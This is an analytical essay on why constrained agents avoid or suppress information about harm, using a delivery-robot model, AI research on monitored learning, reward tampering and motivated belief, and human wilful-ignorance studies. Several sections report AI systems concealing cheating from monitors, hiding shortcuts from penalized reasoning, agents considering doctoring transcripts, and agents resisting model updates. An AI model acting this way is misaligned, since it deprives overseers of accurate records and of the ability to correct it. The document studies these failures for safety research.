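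If the delivery robot's unseen harm counts in the same way, the limit again applies to true harm, and the noisy sensor is worth +1.55. This settles what the robot should maximise, but a learning algorithm must still substitute a number for each missing reading.

### Filling in a missing reading

Suppose the limit of 0.05 applies to the average logged cost after the designer handles missing entries. Without estimating the harm, the designer could count each missing reading as zero, leave it out of the average, or assume the worst. The table compares these three methods with an accurate estimate.

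| Treatment of a missing reading | Reward with sensor off | Reward with noisy sensor on | Worth of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 10 | 9.30 | −0.70 |
| Drop it from the average | 10 | 9.30 | −0.70 |
| Assume the worst | 4.30 | 9.30 | +5.00 |
| Estimate it correctly | 7.75 | 9.30 | +1.55 |

The row for dropped readings is for the case where an empty log passes. If the designer requires some readings, the robot can switch on the sensor for one trip in a hundred, keep to the limit on that trip and take the short route on the other 99. It earns 9.99. The average harm in the log is 0.05, while the true average is almost 0.08. Dropping missing readings is sound when they are missing at random, but here the robot decides which ones are missing.

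Assuming the worst means counting every short trip without a reading as a full unit of harm. The robot can then take the short route on only 5% of trips with the sensor off, so it would give up as much as 5.00 in reward to use a sensor whose readings are worth 1.55. It would give up the other 3.45 just to start the log, even if the sensor were broken. This overvaluation wastes reward, but it does lead the robot to use the sensor.

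*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compares several ways of handling unseen rewards, using a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can ask to see its reward on any step, but loses 0.2 each time it asks. An agent that counted unseen rewards as zero asked all the time. An agent that learned only from observed rewards asked only when watering. A third agent trained a model to predict its rewards and used the predictions in place of the missing ones. It soon stopped asking but kept watering the plants properly.

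This is partly because incurring a charge of 0.2 to see a reward of 1 is worthwhile if the reward would otherwise count as zero. That does not explain why the first agent also incurred the charge while it was only walking about. When an unseen loss counts as zero, the agent instead has a reason to stay unmonitored. Learning only from seen costs could be just as bad, since an agent that initially took an unmonitored action to be harmless would never see anything to correct that estimate.

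An estimate gives the right incentive only if it is accurate. When the plant-watering robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, its predictions carried over well to the right half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot never saw the penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though the cacti looked different. A delivery robot that logged only its night trips, when the building was nearly empty, would underestimate the harm it did by day. If it could choose when to log, it would have a reason to log only at night.

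Caution reduced this kind of error in another test. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and made the robot plan for the worst of ten drawn at random. It still watered familiar plants, but it watered one unfamiliar kind only about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot. The ordinary robot watered that kind about four times per episode, though this average is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0).

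*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent assume the worst about readings it can never get, however much it explores. In the paper's example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but it never sees what happens when it goes left. It assumes a snake is there and takes the gold, which is the best result it can guarantee. The same assumption can stop an agent from trying actions whose rewards it could have seen with more effort, so the algorithm alternates between pessimistic planning and a search for every reward it might still observe. Without such a search, a delivery robot might give up on the short route before learning that the route is usually clear.

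### Blinding the log

An agent may also be able to change what reaches the program that judges it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study an agent that tampers with the input to its reward function, meaning that it changes how observations relate to the facts that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. An agent that tapes a picture over its camera lens is tampering in this sense, while one that turns its head to change what the camera shows is still within the intended range.

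In their example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds that its observation shows in a goal area. Visiting a certain square adds a fake diamond to its view, so it earns the most by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area. An agent trying to avoid a cost has an easier task, because it only needs to keep its accidents out of view. The delivery robot doesn't even need to tamper with its sensor, because the designer gave it a switch and leaving the sensor off is an action the designer intended it to have.

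Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives by tracing every path from an observation to the reward in causal diagrams. If every path runs through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. This is true of the delivery robot under a limit on true harm, because a sensor reading affects reward and harm only through the robot's choice of route. A charge for recorded harm adds a path from the sensor to the charge that bypasses this choice, so the robot can gain by stopping readings from triggering the charge.

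They point out that an agent has less reason to tamper if it shares its observations with the reward function, because it may need the information itself. If the two have separate sensors, the agent can disable the reward function's sensor and keep its own. So far the delivery robot has not needed the sensor for its own work. If the same device also read door numbers, and that saved the robot more than 0.70 per trip, the robot would leave the noisy sensor on despite the log. If it had a second camera for the door numbers, it would switch the logging sensor off again.

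The sensor could also help the robot avoid collisions. Suppose that hitting someone spoils the delivery and loses the robot ℓ units of reward. With the sensor off, the robot earns 10 − 0.08ℓ by always taking the short route. With the noisy sensor on and a limit of 0.05, it can earn 9.3025 − 0.05ℓ. The robot does better with the sensor on when ℓ is above 23.25, which is also the threshold above which it would take the detour after an alarm even without the limit. For the perfect sensor, the threshold is 6. The robot therefore accepts the log only if a collision would lose it enough reward that it would stay within the limit anyway.

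Replacing the limit with a charge for each recorded accident requires an even larger stake. With a charge of λ, the robot uses the noisy sensor only if ℓ exceeds 23.25 + λ/4, because it is also charged for the people the sensor misses. At a charge of 60, ℓ has to exceed 38.25. Raising the charge to make the robot more careful can therefore make it switch off the sensor.

Everitt and colleagues consider two solutions. The first is a reward function that takes in the whole history of actions and observations. Such a function could charge the robot 0.08, the accurate estimate in the table of treatments, for every short trip with the sensor off. They warn that a function which rewards only one exact course of action is impractical, because programming that course directly would usually be easier. The second solution bases rewards on the agent's beliefs, so it relies on the agent to draw the right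 conclusions from what it sees.

### Hiding what the agent did

Disguising an action can keep it out of the record as effectively as switching off a sensor. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an AI system that learns by trial and error and can earn its reward by cheating. Cheating earns 1 but takes effort k, and concealing it takes a further effort c. A monitor detects open cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability d₂. The penalty is that a detected cheat earns no reward. The expected payoffs are then

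open cheating: 1 − d₁ − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d₂ − c − k

Concealed cheating yields more than open cheating whenever d₁ − d₂ is greater than c. For example, if the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and k and c are both 0.05, open cheating yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.60. On a task the system cannot solve honestly, giving up yields 0, so the penalty leads it to conceal its cheating instead of stopping. Detection alone would prevent this only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating.

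Hochberg also considers a fine on top of the lost reward. In the same example, a fine equal to the reward lowers the payoff from open cheating to −0.85 and from concealed cheating to 0.30, so the advantage of concealment roughly doubles. If the monitor never flags innocent behaviour, giving up becomes the better choice once the fine is more than twice the reward. This works only because the monitor catches 30% of concealed cheating. No fine would be large enough if the monitor caught none, as when the delivery robot's log is off.

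The model assumes that the system learns which behaviour is rewarded and that its effort reduces its training reward. It shows when concealment would bring the most reward, but not how often real systems have learned to conceal. As concealed cheating replaces open cheating, the monitor flags fewer runs, so a developer might not notice the change.

Hochberg recounts a July 2026 incident in which AI agents tried to alter a record. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit their transcripts and considered ways to doctor those transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their commands. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors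 rely on. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning, and Hochberg notes that the incident does not establish that training against a monitor had taught them to hide what they were doing.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to earn the training reward without doing the intended task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

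Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

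In this run, the model kept taking shortcuts and left more of them out of its reasoning. None of these figures suggests that it became less able to recognise them. It resembles a delivery robot that hears the alarm and omits it from its report, rather than one that leaves its sensor off and has no alarm to report.

The 61% figure also overstates how much disclosure fell, because it measures how often certain terms appeared. If shortcuts and the features that accompany them both became 26% more common, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled.

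## Declining to draw the inference

Suppose the delivery robot cannot switch off its noisy sensor, and the rule again forbids the short route whenever its belief exceeds 0.1. Every alarm forces it onto the detour. If the robot could keep its belief at 0.08 after an alarm, it would take the short route every time. Skipping the inference would gain it 1.49 and raise the collision rate from 1.6% to 8%, as leaving the sensor off did.

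This gain comes entirely from the rule. Under a limit of 0.05 on true harm, a robot that ignored its alarms would earn 7.75 instead of 9.30. An exact Bayesian must draw the inference in either case, but an agent may be able to decline if its reasoning takes effort or if something other than the evidence helps shape its beliefs.

### When thinking takes effort

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, treat choosing an algorithm as a decision like any other, so a long computation can lower the agent's utility. In one of their examples, a person wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. The answer follows from the number alone, but if the number is long, most people would do best to pass.

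The same reasoning applies to evidence that has already arrived. In another of their examples, an agent has to guess a hidden bit and holds a series of signals about it. Each signal is right with the same probability, reading one reduces the agent's utility by c, and a correct guess is worth 1. If the signals are right 80% of the time and c is 0.1, the agent does best to read one signal and ignore the rest. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, because one becomes confident early and stops before reaching the stronger evidence on the other side.

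Processing an alarm takes effort, which gives the delivery robot an ordinary reason not to do it, and a constraint can add a second reason. Under the limit on true harm, the robot would process its readings as long as the effort reduced its reward by less than 1.55 per trip. Under the belief threshold, it would leave them unprocessed even if processing took no effort. An operator could therefore tell the two reasons apart by reducing the effort required and watching whether the robot starts to use its alarms.

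### Choosing what to believe

Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, model an agent with some freedom to choose its beliefs as two selves with the same preferences. The first self sees a signal, updates by Bayes' rule, and then picks a belief for the second self. The second self takes that belief at face value and chooses the action that looks best under it. The payoff may depend on the action, the true state and the adopted belief. The first self knows how the second will act, and picks the belief that gives the highest expected payoff under the correct probabilities.

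The delivery robot's rule fits this model. The short route yields 10 if the adopted belief is at most 0.1 and, say, 0 otherwise, while the detour always yields 4.

What the agent can do depends on its menu, the set of beliefs it may adopt given the correct one. Write B(b) for the menu when the correct belief is b. The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives a probability above zero. Deimen and Rivera Mora prove that more information never hurts the agent, in any decision problem, exactly when

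support(b′) ⊆ support(b) implies B(b) ⊆ B(b′)

In words, ruling out states must never remove a belief from the menu. "More information" has Blackwell's meaning here.

One direction of the proof repeats the copying argument. If every belief on the menu before a signal remains there after every possible result, the agent can always adopt the belief and take the action it would have chosen without the signal. For the other direction, suppose some belief is on the menu before the signal but not after one of its results. Let the agent earn 1 for holding that belief and 0 for holding any other. It then earns 1 for certain without the signal and less than 1 on average with it.

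The condition depends only on which states are possible, as the robot's two states illustrate. Any belief strictly between 0 and 1 leaves both states open, and some noisy signal can move the robot from any such belief to any other. The menus at all these beliefs must therefore be identical, or a signal could remove an option. No later signal can undo certainty, so the menus at 0 and 1 may be larger than the common menu, but they must contain all of it.

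### Three robots under the same rule

An exact Bayesian fails the condition because its menu contains only the correct belief and changes with every signal. Deimen and Rivera Mora call an agent "deductive" if it can adopt any belief that assigns zero probability to any state the evidence has ruled out. A deductive agent also fails, because its menu stays the same while the evidence is inconclusive but shrinks to a single belief once there is proof. An agent that can adopt any belief at any time meets the condition.

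The table gives results for each kind of robot when it starts at 0.08 and the threshold is 0.1. Without a sensor, all three kinds earn 10 and hit someone on 8% of trips.

| What the robot may believe | Worth of noisy sensor | Worth of perfect sensor | Collisions, noisy | Collisions, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct belief | −1.49 | −0.48 | 1.6% | 0% |
| Anything not disproved | 0 | −0.48 | 8% | 0% |
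| Anything | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |

The deductive robot has no reason to avoid the noisy sensor, because an alarm leaves some chance that the route is clear and the robot can keep its belief at 0.08. An alarm from the perfect sensor is proof, so the robot must raise its belief to 1 and take the detour. The robot that can believe anything ignores even that proof. It has no reason to avoid a sensor, but giving it one doesn't make anyone safer. The theorem concerns the agent's own payoff, so a designer should not take an agent's willingness to look as a sign that it will act on what it finds.

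Information can still be useful to a completely free agent if the agent has its own reasons to avoid harm. If a collision also reduced the robot's reward by 75 units, the free robot would adopt a belief above 0.1 after an alarm, because it would then want to take the detour.

Deimen and Rivera Mora give the example of a patient who takes comfort in believing that her health is good. Surgery is worth 2/3 whatever her condition, while a minor treatment is worth 1 if her health is decent and 0 if it is poor. She also gets comfort worth √q − √0.5, where q is the probability of decent health that she adopts and 0.5 is the probability that the evidence initially supports. If she can believe anything, she convinces herself that her health is certainly decent and chooses the minor treatment, although surgery has the higher expected medical payoff.

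A conclusive test is worth +0.24 to this patient, because she gets the right treatment and can still choose a comfortable belief. It is worth −0.17 to a deductive patient and −0.04 to an exact Bayesian. If the test were wrong once in a thousand times, the deductive patient would also value it at +0.24, because the remaining doubt would let her believe what she likes while hardly affecting her treatment.

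It is hard to say how many real agents meet the condition, which requires an agent to be at least as free in what it believes after conclusive proof as before it. Deimen and Rivera Mora take no position on whether that is reasonable, but they suggest the condition may fit people who use new facts to build a more comforting story.

Better information can hurt an exact Bayesian only because the payoff can depend on the belief itself. Whitmeyer studies ordinary problems, where the payoff depends only on the action and the state, and agents that distort every correct belief in a fixed way they cannot choose. He proves that Bayes' law is the only updating rule under which better information is never worse in any problem and is strictly better in at least one. For example, an agent that always moves halfway from its old belief to the correct one can lose by getting finer evidence. Suppose it faces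 the earlier gamble, which pays 20 or −30 at even odds. With a signal that leaves the correct probability of the good state at 0 or 3/4, it earns 5 on average. With a finer signal that splits the 3/4 evenly into 5/8 and 7/8, it earns only 4.58, because it underreacts to the 5/8 and turns down a gamble worth taking. This agent only loses from its mistake, unlike the robot that gains by keeping its belief at 0.08.

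### Rewards computed from a belief

In these examples, the payoff depends on beliefs because of a rule or a feeling. Some researchers have proposed computing an AI agent's whole reward from its beliefs, because an agent rewarded for what its sensors show can do well by faking their input. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and that the designer define utility over the states in that model.

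In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches a state that may change at random every four steps. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but it leaves its observations alone because it can match the state 87.5% of the time with a true view and only half the time with a fake one. Hibbard proves this for two small examples but offers no general theorem. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, the agent would have no further reason to look once its model was accurate.

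The utility in this proposal is an average over states, weighted by their probabilities in the model. A safety cost of the same form would charge the robot λ times its belief that someone is there, for every short trip. If a(o) is the chance that it takes the short route after observation o, its expected charge is

Σₒ P(o) a(o) λ b′ₒ = λ Σₒ a(o) P(o and person there) = λ × P(collision)

A penalty that is linear in a correct belief therefore equals, on average, a penalty on true harm, so the robot gains nothing from ignorance. At λ = 60, the noisy sensor is worth +2.35, the same as when the designer penalized true harm.

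The equality holds only if the agent's belief is correct, and Hibbard protects that correctness through the way his agent learns. The agent judges possible actions by the future utility it expects from them, but it chooses whichever model best explains its history, so the prospect of more utility cannot influence its choice of model.

Everitt and colleagues examine what happens when the agent's actions can influence its predictive model, the part that turns observations into beliefs. A belief is stored as a list of numbers, and two models may order those numbers differently. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour if the second replaced it.

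An agent that foresees this may want to preserve its present model. If it expects its later self to act on a new model, it has a reason to stop the change or to make sure the reward function changes to match. For example, the delivery robot might resist an update that would make it better at recognising people. Everitt and colleagues show that the motive disappears if the agent plans as though its present model would also guide all its later choices, and does not treat later models as evidence about the world. Their result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

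Both designs score future events with the agent's current model. If they used its later model instead, an agent penalized for harm it believes is likely could reduce the penalty by switching to a model that predicts less harm.

Even an agent with no motive to alter its model can exploit a reward function that misreads it. If the function measures danger using one number in the model, but the model records some dangers in another, the agent can earn more reward by entering dangerous situations that the function scores as safe. Everitt and colleagues add that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent only what some future observation might reveal. If a collision would leave no trace in anything the robot later observes, the robot's belief need not register it, and a cost computed from that belief would then omit the collision.

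### When training can alter the belief

In many learning agents, one neural network produces both the estimate of the hidden state and the action, and the same training adjusts both. Training then takes the place of Deimen and Rivera Mora's first self, since it shapes the estimate the agent will act on. It can do this without computing the correct belief, because it reinforces whatever raised the score.

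Suppose the robot's score for a short trip is 10 − λq, where q is its own estimate that someone is there. Lowering q raises the score whatever the evidence, so without some opposing pressure training would drive q to zero. A designer might supply that pressure by subtracting w times the squared error of the estimate, with q checked later against whether someone was there. If the correct probability is p, the best estimate for the score on a short trip is

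q = p − λ/(2w), or 0 if this is negative

The estimate is too low for any finite w, and a larger charge lowers it further. Take λ = 60 and w = 50. After an alarm, an honest estimate of 0.258 makes the short route worth −5.5, so the detour, worth 4, is better. Cutting the estimate to zero removes a charge of 15.5 and adds only 3.3 to the expected penalty for error, which raises the short route's value to 6.7. The robot therefore takes the short route after every alarm, although the designer meant the charge to prevent this.

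The robot can comply with the belief threshold on every trip without being wrong on average. It can estimate a 0.08 probability that someone is there, whether or not the alarm sounds. Someone is there on 8% of those trips, so the estimate is calibrated, and an auditor who checked only calibration would find no fault in it.

Blurring can also lower a linear charge if it hides a difference that still affects the robot's choices. Suppose someone is on the short route on 15% of day trips and 1% of night trips, with equally many of each, and the short route is worth 10 by day but only 4 at night. With λ = 60 and a correct belief, the short route by day is worth 10 − 9 = 1 after the charge, so the robot takes the detour. If the estimate ignores the time of day, it is 0.08 on every trip, and the short route by day is worth 10 − 4.8 = 5.2. The robot then takes the short route by day and the detour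 at night. Its estimate is right on average, but on day trips, when it takes the short route, the estimate is about half the true probability.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar gap in agents that learn what to value while they act. It calls the learning "unriggable" if no policy can change what the agent expects to learn. A correct Bayesian belief has this property, but an agent can still manipulate unriggable learning. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the agent's task is now much easier.

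### What experiments could show

The closest experiment comes from the same paper. An agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it loses 0.1 with each step. It learns which career is right for it by visiting a parent and asking. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's model of the world includes this, but its reward stays an even mixture of the two careers' rewards until it asks.

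Over 1,000 training runs, the agent learned to go straight to the money without asking. This earned 4.9 under its own mixed reward but −0.1 under the true reward. A second agent, whose reward depended on what the mother would have said, went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The first agent's planner had the answer, but the part that set its reward had not been updated with it. However, the researchers wrote the three possible beliefs by hand, and those beliefs concerned rewards, not safety costs. The result shows that an agent can learn to exploit a missing update, but not whether training would make a belief less precise if the agent had to learn it.

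*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews work that penalises signals read from inside language models. Some models improved, while others learned to evade detection. A brief literature search found no direct test of whether an agent's learned estimate loses information about harm when a penalty is computed from that estimate.

The delivery robot example could be turned into an experiment. The sensor would stay on throughout, so that the agent could not avoid receiving the evidence. One group of agents would be penalized for true harm, and a second for harm as estimated by a model trained only for accuracy. In a third group, training for reward would also change the estimator. A fourth group would have no safety penalty. This control is needed because the robot's reward doesn't depend on people, so its network might discard the alarm simply because it doesn't help earn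 reward.

After training, the experimenters would freeze each network and train a new classifier to detect people from its internal state. If the classifier succeeded where the agent's own estimate failed, the network would have kept the information and left it out of the estimate. If the classifier failed only in the third group, the penalty itself would have trained the network not to draw the inference.

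The belief threshold gives a testable numerical prediction. The way around the rule that loses the least accuracy is to lower the estimate after an alarm from 0.258 to 0.1. This gains 1.49 of reward per trip and adds 0.0062 to the average squared error. An optimal agent would therefore lower its estimate when the weight on accuracy was below about 240, and report honestly above that.

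## Evidence from people, organisations and language models

Economists have studied a human version of the delivery robot's choice for almost twenty years. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two options that paid both them and an anonymous stranger. Option A always paid the participant $6, and option B always paid $5. The stranger's payment depended on which of two equally likely cases applied.

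| | Participant gets | Stranger gets if interests conflict | Stranger gets if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* describes an experiment in which one group knew that their interests conflicted with a stranger's. A second group saw only their own payments but could click a button to reveal the stranger's for free. In the informed group, 26% chose option A, compared with 63% in the second group, where 44% never clicked the button.

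A fixed weight on harm to the stranger cannot explain this. Suppose a participant values each dollar the stranger receives at λ dollars of their own. Without clicking, both options give the stranger $3 on average, so the participant takes A, which is worth 6 + 3λ. After clicking, anyone with λ above 1/4 takes A when interests align and B when they conflict, which is worth 5.5 + 5λ on average. Clicking therefore gains 2λ − 0.5, which is positive for exactly the people who would choose B if they knew that interests conflicted. About 74% should therefore have clicked, but only 56% did.

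A belief-threshold constraint fits better. Suppose a participant refuses to take A when the chance that it leaves the stranger with $1 is above, say, 0.8. Before clicking, that chance is 0.5, so A is acceptable and pays $6. Clicking would rule out A half the time and lower the participant's average payment to $5.50, so the information is worth −$0.50 even though it is free and perfect. This participant is more like the delivery robot than the manager in the repair model, who always wanted perfect information.

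Later studies support the basic result. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in versions of this game and found that 40% avoided the information. Generous choices fell by 15.6 percentage points when people could avoid it. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* gives the fall as from 55% to 39%. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) describes an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, where the average fall was 20 percentage points.

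Studies find avoidance fairly consistently, but the amount varies widely. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. They also list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some involving donations.

### Why people do not look

People who look choose more generously than people who don't, but this comparison alone proves little. Someone who stays ignorant has no reason to take B, whatever their motive for not looking, and generous people may be more likely to look in the first place. In the meta-analysis, people who sought the information were 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously than people who received it automatically. Such selection cannot explain the fall from 55% to 39%, because those are the rates among everyone who could not avoid the information and everyone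 who could.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many people the information would have swayed. Out of every 100 people who could avoid it, 60 looked, and about 62% of those, or 37 people, chose generously. If all 100 had been informed, 55 would have chosen generously. So about 18 of the 40 who didn't look would have been generous if they had known, assuming that the 60 who looked would have made the same choices either way. The remaining 22 would have taken A regardless, so the information had no value to them and their failure to look is not information avoidance.

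The usual explanation for the 18 is self-image. People can take the extra dollar and still think of themselves as fair if they never learn that it hurt anyone. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with a control condition in which the money that would have gone to the participant went to a second stranger. The choices, the hidden information and the effort of revealing it were the same, but participants who looked no longer had to choose between giving up their own money and feeling selfish for keeping it.

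| Study | Avoided information, own money at stake | Avoided information, only strangers' money at stake | Share of avoidance attributed to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online 1 | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| Online 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| Online 3 | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| Students | 62% | 41% | 34% |

Most of the avoidance remained when participants had no money of their own to protect. The older method, which subtracts the share of people who act selfishly when informed, would have attributed more than half of the online avoidance to image concerns. The journal version, *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), used data from 6,421 people and reached the same conclusion.

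Even the smaller estimate may be too high. A person who always takes the most money has no use for the information when their own payment is at stake, but may want it when dividing money between strangers. That person would add to the difference between the columns even though they don't need ignorance as an excuse.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, addressed this by giving the same 878 people several kinds of choice. When people divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% avoided the information. When they chose between a fair and an efficient division for two charities, 20.4% did, a difference small enough to be chance. When one option was simply better for a charity and no worse for anyone else, 13.5% still didn't look.

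They then looked for people who avoided information only when their own money was at stake, and who were generous when informed but selfish when they could stay ignorant. This is the pattern we would expect from people using ignorance as an excuse, and it accounted for just 21% of the avoidance in choices involving their own money. A third of that avoidance came from people who didn't look in any of the three situations, which suggests inattention. Another 19% came from people who looked only when there was no trade-off, perhaps because they disliked making trade-offs.

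The shares are approximate because each person made only one choice with hidden information in each situation, so a careless click could put someone in the wrong category. Of the people who avoided information at least once, 16% did so only when choosing between the two charities, where none of their own money was at stake. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest that these people may have been leaving a hard choice to chance.

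Guilt is closely related to self-image, and both differ from fear of being caught. In the 20-country experiment, people more prone to guilt than shame responded more strongly to information about harm. Publishing choices online for all participants to see made almost no difference. This counts against fear of being caught as the main explanation, at least when the audience is strangers.

In another experiment, some people paid to stop someone else from finding out. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) describes participants who could divide $10 with another person or leave the game with $9. If they left, the other person would never know that there had been $10 to share. In this version 40% left, although they could have kept the full $10 by sharing nothing. When the other person would not learn about the game either way, almost nobody left. These participants already knew what their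 choice would do, so they were avoiding the other person's knowledge, much as the delivery robot avoids a log.

Inattention explains much of people's failure to look. Exley and Kessler ran a version in which the participant earned the same amount from both options, so looking could only help them do better for the stranger. Even so, 47% did not look. The figure fell to 25% when participants had to decide whether to reveal the information before they could choose an option. Over 90% of people in this version chose the better option for the stranger when they saw the payments, so most understood the outcome and cared about it.

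Small changes to the screen have had similar effects elsewhere, and Grossman and Hua report that time pressure makes people less likely to look. In Hua (2025), *I Didn't Know Either*, people also looked more often after learning that most others had looked.

The game therefore provides evidence that some people act as if bound by a belief threshold. It also shows that an observer who counted every failure to look as information avoidance would greatly overestimate how many do.

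### Liability that depends on knowledge

Pozzi and colleagues pointed out that recklessness usually carries a heavier penalty than negligence. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in the United States, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of it but were not. A test result can therefore turn a minor offence into a serious one by making the person aware of the risk.

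Suppose the company that runs the delivery robot must pay a fine for each collision, with one amount if there was no warning and another if the robot went ahead after an alarm. Nothing else limits the company's choices. The table gives its best expected reward, after fines, with and without the noisy sensor.

| Fine without warning | Fine after an alarm | Reward without sensor | Reward with sensor | Worth of sensor |
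|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.20 | 9.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 9.20 | 8.35 | −0.85 |
| 10 | 500 | 9.20 | 8.35 | −0.85 |
| 50 | 50 | 6.00 | 7.71 | +1.71 |

When the fine depends on knowledge, the company prefers not to have the sensor. Raising the higher fine from 50 to 500 makes no difference because the company never pays it. With the sensor, the robot takes the detour after every alarm, and without it there are no alarms. The company wants the sensor only when the fine for harm without a warning exceeds 23.25. This rule works like a belief threshold, except that exceeding the threshold brings a larger fine instead of a ban.

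Penalties also depend on how the ignorance came about. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, reviewed experiments on how people assign blame. Those who cause harm after choosing not to know receive less blame than those who knew, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. Observers suspect that someone who declined to find out already had a rough idea of the answer and would probably have gone ahead even if they had known. In one experiment, a chief executive launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. Participants thought the executive would have been more likely to launch it knowingly if the ignorance was deliberate. Observers assign less blame if the information was expensive to get.

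Courts have tried to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011, a company called Pentalpha had copied a rival's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check for patent infringement without telling him it had copied the design, and he missed the rival's patent. Pentalpha had in effect chosen a check that was likely to miss the problem, as the delivery robot did when it chose a sensor with a high miss rate because it needed a belief just below its threshold.

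The offence required knowledge, and the Court held that wilful blindness could satisfy this requirement. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness and negligence, which were not enough. An operator who thinks there is an 8% chance that someone is on the route, and leaves the sensor off, would probably not meet the test, because 8% is not a high probability. The doctrine therefore applies to people who are almost sure of the harm, but not to those who would learn the most from a free test.

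Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by treating the two alike. This is the main defence of liability based on knowledge, that a person punished for knowing should actually have known. Kirfel and colleagues describe ordinary judgements that give it some support, since people do see a moral difference between wilful blindness and knowledge. But the defence is about punishing individuals fairly, and a rule that does so can still discourage tests.

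Since 1996, US rules have required people who sell homes built before 1978 to disclose any lead paint they know about and hand over any test reports, but not to test for lead. A seller who tests and finds lead has to tell every potential buyer who makes an offer, while one who has never tested can truthfully report no knowledge. Defenders can argue that requiring tests would burden every owner of an old house, including those whose houses have no lead. The rules instead give the buyer ten days to arrange an inspection, which leaves the decision to someone who benefits from knowing.

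The rules make ignorance useful to sellers, but we can't infer from the rules alone how many sellers skip the test for that reason. Motive is also hard to establish in cases that look like deliberate ignorance. Kirfel and colleagues begin with Facebook, which said it had been unaware that the firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. At a Senate hearing in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg accepted that the company should have known, which is the legal description of negligence. Senator Richard Blumenthal called it "in effect willful blindness". Deciding between negligence and willful blindness would require knowing what Facebook suspected and why it didn't check.

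### Incentive, haste or inability

A homeowner who never tests for lead might fear that a bad result would hurt the sale of the house, be too busy to arrange a test, or not know that old paint can contain lead. Any agent that fails to check for harm might likewise have an incentive to stay ignorant, be acting in haste (which here includes inattention and the wish to save effort), or be unable to tell what to check or what the result means. Only in the first case is the agent avoiding information because of its constraint.

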